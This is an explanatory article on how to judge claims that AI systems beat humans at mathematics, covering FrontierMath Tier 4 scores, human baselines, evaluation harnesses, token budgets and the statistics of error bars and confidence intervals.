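# Judging claims that AI systems outperform humans at mathematics and other narrow cognitive tasks

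## What a claim of superhuman performance says

Claims that AI systems outperform people mostly concern narrow cognitive tasks, such as solving competition problems, finding faults in software or proving theorems. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known claims come from mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes in *AI in math* that the subject suits such tests because a computer can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the edge of human knowledge. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems.

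Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, is a set of research-level problems. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 the best score was 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). This rise compares AI systems only with earlier AI systems. Comparing them with mathematicians would need further evidence, because nobody appears to have published a score for people on Tier 4. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, gives only an estimate of effort: a researcher in the right branch would need several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. People have attempted other FrontierMath problems, at a competition at MIT, but not this set.

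### FrontierMath's tiers and the Tier 4 record

FrontierMath began in November 2024 as a collection of new, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) tested six leading models and found none could solve more than 2% of the problems. The benchmark now has four tiers. 量子位 compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate exercises and mathematical olympiads, though with more advanced tools allowed. Tier 2 suits an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions students work on early in a doctorate. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4. Each spent some weeks on a short research project in their own field, then compressed the result into one question whose answer a computer can check. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, but has had 43 since Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026.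 Two of those are public, so scores are normally based on the other 41.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 was released, AI models had together solved three of its problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 non-public problems, or 31%, by January 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

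The June correction changed the problem set, so scores from before and after it are not exactly comparable. On the corrected problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch AI's test and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI measured that score itself, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives each score as the maximum at any effort setting (roughly, how much reasoning the model does before it answers). Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

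### Better than whom

"Superhuman" means better than people at a stated task, but the description is incomplete without specifying which people. It can mean at least four things: that a system outperforms typical people, the average specialist, the best specialists, or everyone who has tried the task.

Outperforming typical people at advanced mathematics is a low bar. Most adults would presumably score zero on Tier 4, so a single right answer would put a system above them. Comparing a system with typical people is more informative on tasks they can do. Mint recounts in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* that around 2021 OpenAI gave a basic arithmetic test to a group of children between nine and 12, who scored 60%, and to its own model, which scored 55%. The children's result is a simple human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same problems.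 A proper baseline also states the conditions, such as the time and tools people had.

A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize found in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels, and summarized this as surpassing the human baseline in efficiency. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, wrote of "effectively reaching human parity". The comparison is with the median person tested, so it doesn't show how Astra would do against the best players.

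A comparison with the average specialist depends heavily on which specialty is meant. Epoch AI's estimate of several hours assumes a researcher in the relevant branch, and a mathematician from another branch may make no progress. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems in 2024. None was really in his area, and he told Besiroglu and colleagues that they "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Mathematicians drawn from every branch would therefore score much lower on average than experts in the relevant branch on the same problems.

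The best specialists on Tier 4 include the people who wrote the problems and found the answers. A score of 100% would only match their answer key. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI system, since each writer builds a problem around a result from their own research and never faces it as an unfamiliar question. Still, when people already know the correct answers to a test, a system can match their accuracy or answer faster, but it cannot be more accurate than they are.

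To show that a system is better than everyone who has tried, an evaluator needs problems that people have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, giving each system a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. That result supports a stronger claim of outperforming people than a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 does, but only for those two problems.

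How much stronger depends on how many people had tried, and how hard. Thomas Bloom's catalogue holds 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them unsolved according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, and presumably some have had far more attention than others. Bloom chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty, so they are less likely to have stayed unsolved through neglect. Neglect is less likely still for famous questions. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. This is a limited claim, because a result that people and a system reach together does not show what the system can do alone.

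### The same score under different claims

Suppose a test has ten problems, two from each of five branches of mathematics, and an AI system solves eight, missing both topology problems.

| People who take the test | Their score | Is the system's 8 out of 10 better? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults, on average | 0 out of 10 | Yes |
| Mathematicians from all five branches, on average | 3 out of 10 | Yes |
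| The best single mathematician | 6 out of 10 | Yes |
| The best topologist, on the two topology problems | 2 out of 2 | No, the system has 0 out of 2 |
| Everyone who has tried, taken together | 10 out of 10 | No |

A headline that the system "beats the best mathematicians" is right if every mathematician has to attempt all ten problems, but wrong if the topologist can attempt only the topology problems. Even a system that solved all ten would only match what people have done collectively. Suppose one of the topology problems is replaced with a question that nobody has ever solved. A system that solves only that question scores one out of ten, which is worse than the average mathematician, but it has done something no person had done before.

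### Breadth, speed and cost

The system beats the best single mathematician in the table because it solves both problems in four of the five branches, while a mathematician with six right answers can have solved both in three at most. That is an advantage in breadth of knowledge, which is different from depth in any one branch. Tier 4 covers analysis, number theory, combinatorics, topology and algebraic geometry, among other fields. There may well be no living mathematician who could score 97.6% across all of it, though nobody has checked. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought in 2024 that without a real expert in the area, the way to solve such problems was to use a graduate student in a related field, perhaps with an AI system and algebra software. Breadth is useful even if each problem is one that some specialist could have solved.

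A system can also be faster or cheaper than people without being more accurate, or more accurate without being faster or cheaper. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but no more accurately than a careful one. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reports that OpenAI announced ten solutions to open mathematics problems before Astra's launch and put the total price of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) at about $2,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, and people worked with the model afterwards to turn its arguments into papers. A price per solution that leaves out the failures and the human labour understates what the system costs. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds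 more results on major math problems*, that the average result in its October 2026 release took around three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

### What lies behind a percentage

Evaluators usually test a model inside a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model instructions, tools, a budget and sometimes extra attempts or checking. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath lets the model run Python code and sets a token budget of one million, which limits how much text the model may read and write on each problem. A run is one pass of a system through all the problems of a benchmark, with one attempt at each.

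The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model selects notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with another harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

A score also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, as judged by someone who knows the right answers. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports 88.0% for Astra in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The extra attempts are less useful to someone who does not know the answer and cannot check it, because they cannot tell which of the four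 to believe. The statement that AI systems have solved every Tier 4 problem sets an even lower bar, because it pools the attempts of different models at different times. It is compatible with Astra missing a problem in the run that gave 97.6%.

Scores also vary by chance. Run-to-run variance is how much a system's score changes when an evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. Epoch AI estimates a standard error of 6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19%, which is imprecise because the test has only 48 problems.

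The meaning of a score also depends on what earns the point. The four tiers of FrontierMath consist of final-answer problems, which are graded only on the answer, such as a number or formula, and not on the argument for it. The model submits a short program that returns the answer and receives one point or none. The designers wanted guesses made without doing the mathematics to be right no more than 1% of the time, but a model can still find a correct answer by a route that would not pass as a proof. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. When the task is a proof, every step must be correct. Experts can check the proof, or the system can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, as FrontierMath Erdős requires.

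None of this helps if the system was exposed to the problems or their solutions, in training or during the test. This exposure is called contamination. To guard against it, an evaluator can keep a held-out set of problems whose statements or solutions it withholds from the system's developer.

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own systems, as OpenAI did for the 97.6%, while third-party evaluators test systems they did not build. Epoch AI is a third-party evaluator, although OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark. MathArena, another evaluator, ran several publicly available models on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* that these models did poorly, just before OpenAI announced its own success at the same contest with an unreleased model. First Proof, a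 group of mathematicians, sets AI systems research questions from its members' unpublished work.

Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot use. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented new results on open problems from an internal model. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but it is harder to establish how the model produced them. According to Engadget, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go "as unverified" until people can replicate them.

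A reader judging a claim of superhuman performance can first check how the evaluator produced the score, how much of it is due to chance, and how many attempts it reflects. The reader can then check whether the answer key is correct, who ran the test, and who had already seen the problems. The claim also needs a score for people on the same problems, under rules that match those for the AI system. A claim about research ability also needs results on unpublished or unsolved problems. The wording of the claim should go no further than the evidence.

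## Checking how the score was produced

Epoch AI publishes its settings for FrontierMath in enough detail to follow a single problem from the prompt to the point.

### One problem, from prompt to point

Every model gets the same prompt. The version Epoch AI had online in November 2026 allows the model to think out loud, run Python code, and submit an answer once it is confident. The model has to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no credit. The prompt also includes advice, such as starting with a high-level plan and checking that the answer meets every condition of the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* has the same prompt, so the limits are no looser for Tier 4 than for the easier tiers.

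If the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, the harness forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. The conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that has not submitted an answer by then scores zero.

Each Python call can run for at most 30 seconds and returns only what the code prints. Nothing carries over between calls, so the model has to print any intermediate result it will need and copy it into the later call. The code can use the standard library and eight other libraries, including SymPy for algebra and pyadic for p-adic numbers. The prompt lists no web search tool.

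One of the sample problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is short enough to work through. It defines a sequence of whole numbers that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by this rule:

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. The p-adic integers contain the whole numbers, and two of them are close if a high power of p divides their difference. Continuity means, roughly, that when n and m are close in this sense, aₙ and aₘ are close too.

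The published solution expresses aₙ as a combination of the nth powers of the four roots of a polynomial built from the rule. The exponential and logarithm extend these powers to p-adic integer exponents, much as in ordinary calculus. The logarithm converges only if the root leaves remainder 1 modulo p. If all four roots do, their product leaves remainder 1 and their sum leaves remainder 4.

The coefficients of the rule give the product and the sum directly:

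- The product of the roots is −370639957, so p must divide 370639958, which is 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811.
- The sum of the roots is 198130309625, so p must divide 198130309621, which is 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811.

The only prime in both lists is 9811, and it leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7. The other two coefficients also fit. The rule becomes aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ − 6aₙ₋₂ + 4aₙ₋₃ − aₙ₋₄ modulo 9811, which continues 0, 1, 2, 3 with 4, 5, 6 and so on.

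A model submits its answer as a Python function that takes no input:

```
def answer():
    return 9811
```

The grader runs the function, again with a 30-second limit, and a script compares the result with the known answer. Epoch AI can check a whole number like this one for an exact match, and a matrix or algebraic expression for equivalence to the known solution. A model that found the condition on the product but overlooked the one on the sum and submitted 1453 would get zero, the same as a model that submitted nothing.

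The hard part of this problem is finding the condition on the roots. After that, Python can factor both numbers in well under a second. A complete proof would also have to show that no smaller prime works, but a model that assumed this would still receive credit. A model can also reach an answer by a shorter route than the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

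On other problems the 30-second limit matters more. Another public problem is to find, to seven decimal places, the share of all primes p for which the powers of 2 take longer to return to 1 modulo p than the powers of 3 do. Epoch AI's solution uses a C++ program to work through 100,000 cases. The work for each case grows with its number, and the total is roughly five billion steps. Plain Python would be far too slow to do this in one call, so a model has to find a faster method or spread the calculation over many calls.

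### Runs, logs and error bars

Epoch AI runs its own evaluations in Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK government. According to Epoch AI, it leaves each model at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. It also leaves the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question, empty.

For most of its tests, Epoch AI publishes a log of every question, with the prompt, the model's response and the score. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that readers have to solve a CAPTCHA to see the logs, which keeps bots from collecting the questions as training data. Epoch AI also shares code that is the same as, or very close to, what it ran. For FrontierMath, the logs cover only the public problems, so outsiders can see how the harness works but not how a model answered the private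 problems that make up the published score.

The number of times Epoch AI runs a model depends on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions, it runs most models 16 times and averages the results. It does the same with a set of mock math competition problems, and uses eight runs for MATH Level 5, an older and easier set. The error bars on its main chart extend one standard error to either side of the average.

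As of November 2026, Epoch AI's description of FrontierMath did not state how many runs a published score is based on. The number was probably one, at least until the spring of 2026. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes GPT-5's published score as the result of a single run. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, it ran the model ten more times on Tier 4 but reported those runs as an additional experiment. Both examples are older than the corrected benchmark of June 2026, and the practice may have changed since. When no number is stated, it is safer to assume that the model had one attempt at each problem.

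Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that each model gets four runs on every problem in its separate collection of unsolved problems. The model can use Python, a command line and web search. Its budget of one million tokens counts only output, and it condenses its earlier work when the conversation gets too long. These conditions are considerably more generous than those for the four tiers, although both collections carry the FrontierMath name.

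OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 itself, so none of Epoch AI's limits necessarily applied to that score.

### How much the token budget matters

Epoch AI raised its token limit from 100,000 to one million in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. A month earlier, it had tested the higher limit on GPT-5 at medium effort, and the model's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29%.

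The larger budget may not account for all of that rise. Under the old limit, GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so solving all of those would have added about three points. The rest could be chance, since each score came from one run, or the tighter limit may have affected the model's work on other problems too. Epoch AI had meant to use the high effort setting here, but a bug in its software selected medium. GPT-5 scored 27% at high effort under the old limit.

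*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and broader measurement. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They let six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, use much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks. The gains are averages over the six models.

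| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
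| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

More tokens helped little on the two software benchmarks, probably because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, using several hundred times as many tokens made almost no difference. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is large but imprecise. With 12 problems, it amounts to between one and two problems, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain.

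The rules were also easier than Epoch AI's. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. More tokens therefore allowed more submissions as well as more thinking. On FrontierMath, allowing more than one submission raised the success rate by 6.4 points, and most of that gain came within three submissions. The 11.7 points therefore can't be used to predict what Epoch AI would find if it raised its limit tenfold again.

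On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while the later ones generally kept gaining as the budget grew. A fixed limit can therefore hold back newer models more than older ones. A model that scores low with a limit of one million tokens may simply have run out of tokens.

### Harness, prompt and provider

The harness can matter more than the budget, especially on tasks that take many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults for a model to fix. In 2025 Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences that large could reverse a ranking if each developer reports results from its own harness.

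Search tools are one reason results differ between harnesses. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled many runs of different systems on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and found 14 problems that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had solved. It was the only one of those systems with web search. Epoch AI thought search was the likely explanation, because some of the problems depend on adapting obscure results. However, search doesn't always raise the total. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's web app, where it could search, and six on Epoch AI's usual harness, though Epoch AI noted that the two sets of problems were not identical.

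The wording of the prompt now matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI compared several widely used versions of GPQA Diamond and found that their instructions differed and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss varied from 74% to 80% across such settings, a difference that chance could produce on a test of that size.

The required answer format used to affect scores more. Epoch AI's grader for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, expects answers in a fixed form. The older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because it often failed to use that form, while picking one of the four options at random would give 25%.

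Many companies offer downloadable models as online services, and Epoch AI found that the choice of company could also change a model's score. It ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and counted failed requests as wrong answers. Some providers refused requests under load, and others cut responses short or allowed less text than they advertised. With gpt-oss, one route to Amazon's service dropped the effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. GLM-4.6, a recent release at the time, had more of these problems than established models did, which is a difficulty for evaluators who want to test new models right away.

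Provider faults have affected FrontierMath scores too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors or timeouts hit eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI sent those straight to grading, where they would generally count as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, three Tier 4 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's published score was 19%, or nine correct answers, but it could have been as high as 25% if the service had worked throughout.

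The computer on which a model runs its code can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allocations of computing resources, keeping everything else the same. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended allocation, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed. Beyond that, the model could complete approaches that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are documented and match. FrontierMath is less exposed to this problem, but a faster machine still gets more done in 30 seconds. Epoch AI limits this effect,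 perhaps deliberately, by specifying ordinary 2025 hardware.

### One harness for all models, or the best for each

An evaluator has to decide whether to give every model the same harness or use the one that best suits each model. A shared harness makes the scores comparable, but it can handicap a model whose developer trained it to work differently. The best available harness gives a better idea of what a model can do, but it makes comparisons harder, and an evaluator who adjusts the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out how far the technology has come.

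ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the difference can be. ARC Prize originally tested models on a deliberately plain harness, without tools or special features. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% with this harness in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

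OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history when it grew too long, a technique known as compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it also uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, which makes it less likely that it designed them for this test.

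By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize had a second harness, called the Provider Adapter, with these features. It tested Astra on both and published the results on the same day. ARC Prize lists a score for each effort setting:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
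| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six on their harness. On the standard harness, scores varied by up to 45 points with the effort setting, but more effort didn't always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. On the Provider Adapter, scores varied by only about three points. In this test, being able to keep earlier work mattered more than how much the model reasoned, since Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points.

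ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and now reports both. The standard score compares Astra with other models under the same conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra plays when it can manage its memory as its developer intended.

The score on the better harness is usually the relevant one for a claim that an AI system outperforms people, because nobody has to use a model with its memory switched off. The claim is then about the model and the harness together. For example, ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with the median person uses the score from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort.

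A harness can also inflate a system's score, above all by giving the system information it would not have in use. McFadyen and colleagues ran each test in two versions, with and without telling the model after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user whose question has no answer key could not give the model this feedback.

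A comparison between models should use the same harness for both. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

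## Working out how much of a score is chance

Even with the same harness and settings, a score is partly luck. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The test could also have included other problems, some of which would have suited the model better or worse. Repeating the test shows how much the answers vary, but not how much the choice of problems matters, because every run uses the same ones.

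### The variance of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combined both effects in one calculation for tests of language models. Miller, writing from Anthropic, borrowed the method from the statistics of experiments. Suppose a model made a very large number of attempts at one problem. The share of attempts that succeed, p, is the model's solve rate on that problem. If an evaluator runs the model K times on n problems and averages the results, then:

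variance of the score = (variance of p across problems + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / n

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the score's variance is its standard error.

The variance of p measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for this model. If the model always solves some problems and never solves others, a different selection of problems could easily contain more of one kind, which would change the score. K does not appear in this term, so extra runs cannot reduce it.

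The mean of p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable single attempts are. For each problem, p(1 − p) is zero if the model always or never solves it, and largest, at 0.25, if the model solves it half the time. Averaging over K runs divides this term by K. Adding problems shrinks both terms, because both are divided by n.

The split matters because it determines how much repeating the test reduces the error. Imagine two models that both score 50% on a test of 100 problems. Model A solves the same 50 problems every time, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each problem. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. After 25 runs, model B's standard error falls to 1 point, but model A's is still 5 points because every run gave the same results.

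### GPT-5 on 290 problems

Real models fall between A and B, and Epoch AI published enough data on GPT-5 to show where it falls. Epoch ran the model 32 times on the 290 private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved an average of 29% in a single attempt, and allowing a second attempt raised the share solved at least once by 5.4 percentage points.

That gain is also the mean of p(1 − p). A second attempt adds a problem to the total only if the first attempt fails, which has probability 1 − p, and the second succeeds, which has probability p. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which equals the pass@2 rate, 1 − (1 − p)², minus the single-attempt rate, p. Its mean over the 290 problems is 0.054.

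The rest is arithmetic:

- Variation between attempts contributes 0.054 / 290 to the variance of one run. The square root is about 0.014, so repeated runs on these problems would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.
- For a single run, the two terms in the formula always add up to the average score times one minus the average score. Here that is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. Dividing by 290 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.7 points.
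- The variance of p is what remains when 0.054 is subtracted from 0.21, or about 0.15.

With these values, the formula gives the standard error for any number of runs:

| Runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems | Part due to varying answers | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

After 32 runs, Epoch AI knew GPT-5's average on these particular problems to within a few tenths of a point. But the 31 extra runs only slightly improved its estimate of how GPT-5 would do on another set of 290 similar problems. One run on 388 problems would have given the same total standard error as 32 runs on 290, with 388 attempts instead of 9,280, though writing another 98 research-level problems is much harder than repeating a run 31 times.

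The gain from repeats is small here because GPT-5's results were fairly consistent. It failed more than half the problems in all 32 runs, and those problems add little or nothing to the mean of p(1 − p). Varying answers accounted for about a quarter of the variance of a single run. In Miller's worked example, where solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they account for two-thirds of the variance, so four runs would halve it. Evaluators therefore need some repeated runs before they can tell how many are worth doing.

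The 1.4 points help in judging small differences between settings. Two runs of the same model on the same problems would typically differ by about 1.9 points, which is 1.4 times the square root of two. If GPT-5's answers varied about as much under Epoch AI's old token limit, two runs at the same setting would often differ by at least the two points by which high effort beat medium effort. The four-point rise with the larger token budget is harder to attribute entirely to chance.

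Miller advises against removing the variation between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it give its most likely answer every time. In his example of a true-or-false test with evenly spread solve rates, a zero temperature turns every rate above a half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The scores then repeat exactly, but the variance across problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one ordinary run, and more runs can no longer reduce it. A zero temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of his examples.

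### How to read an error bar

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh problems, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For one run of GPT-5, the interval is about 24% to 34%.

The error bars on Epoch AI's main chart show one standard error, calculated with a published statistical method that is probably Miller's. Bars of this length contain the true average only about 68% of the time. A reader who wants the more usual 95% interval can double their length.

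Error bars can also rule out luck. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and got 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Both used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. Changes in the model's answers from run to run could produce a typical difference of at most about 3.5 points, even if Anthropic ran the model only once. Epoch AI attributes the ten-point gap to different test settings, which is much more plausible than chance.

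Many published scores have no error bars. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists dozens of results to a tenth of a point without any standard errors. On a test of 41 problems, that last digit has no meaning because one problem is worth 2.4 points.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on Tier 4, or 97.6%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points, and so a 95% interval from 93% to 102%. That interval extends past 100%, which is impossible, and its lower end is too high. The formula does even worse for a system that solves all 41, because it gives a standard error of zero, as though 41 problems were enough to establish that the system never fails.

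A Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that could reasonably have produced the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of from the score. For example, if the true rate is 87.4%, the standard error on 41 problems is 5.2 points, so a score of 40 out of 41 (97.6%) is just within 1.96 standard errors. A lower true rate would put it outside. The 95% Wilson interval for that score therefore runs from about 87% to 99.6%. For a perfect score, it would run from 91% to 100%.

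The interval applies to a hypothetical, much larger set of problems that similar mathematicians would have written to the same Tier 4 brief and that would have passed the same checks. Astra would probably solve between 87% and 99.6% of them. The 87% lower bound does not extend to research mathematics as a whole, where most questions do not have a short answer that a computer can check.

The interval also assumes that 40 out of 41 came from one run chosen in advance. But OpenAI reported the best score at any effort setting, and the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. If a model were equally capable at five effort settings, its best score would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. This may have raised Astra's score, though not by much if the model was already close to 100% at every setting.

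When a test has few problems, chance can produce a large gap between scores or hide a real difference. GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven (25%) of the 28 problems in the original Tier 4 that OpenAI had access to, and 11 (55%) of the 20 that it did not. Epoch AI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. A Fisher exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a probability of about 7% for a gap at least this unlikely if access made no difference. The 30-point gap is therefore only borderline evidence of a real difference, and it is in the opposite direction from what one would expect if access had helped.

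### Comparing two systems on the same problems

Here are the Tier 4 results that OpenAI listed for four systems, with the number of problems that best matches each score and a 95% Wilson interval:

| System | Score | Problems solved, out of 41 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 87% to 99.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | 74% to 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 69% to 91% |
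| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 58% to 84% |

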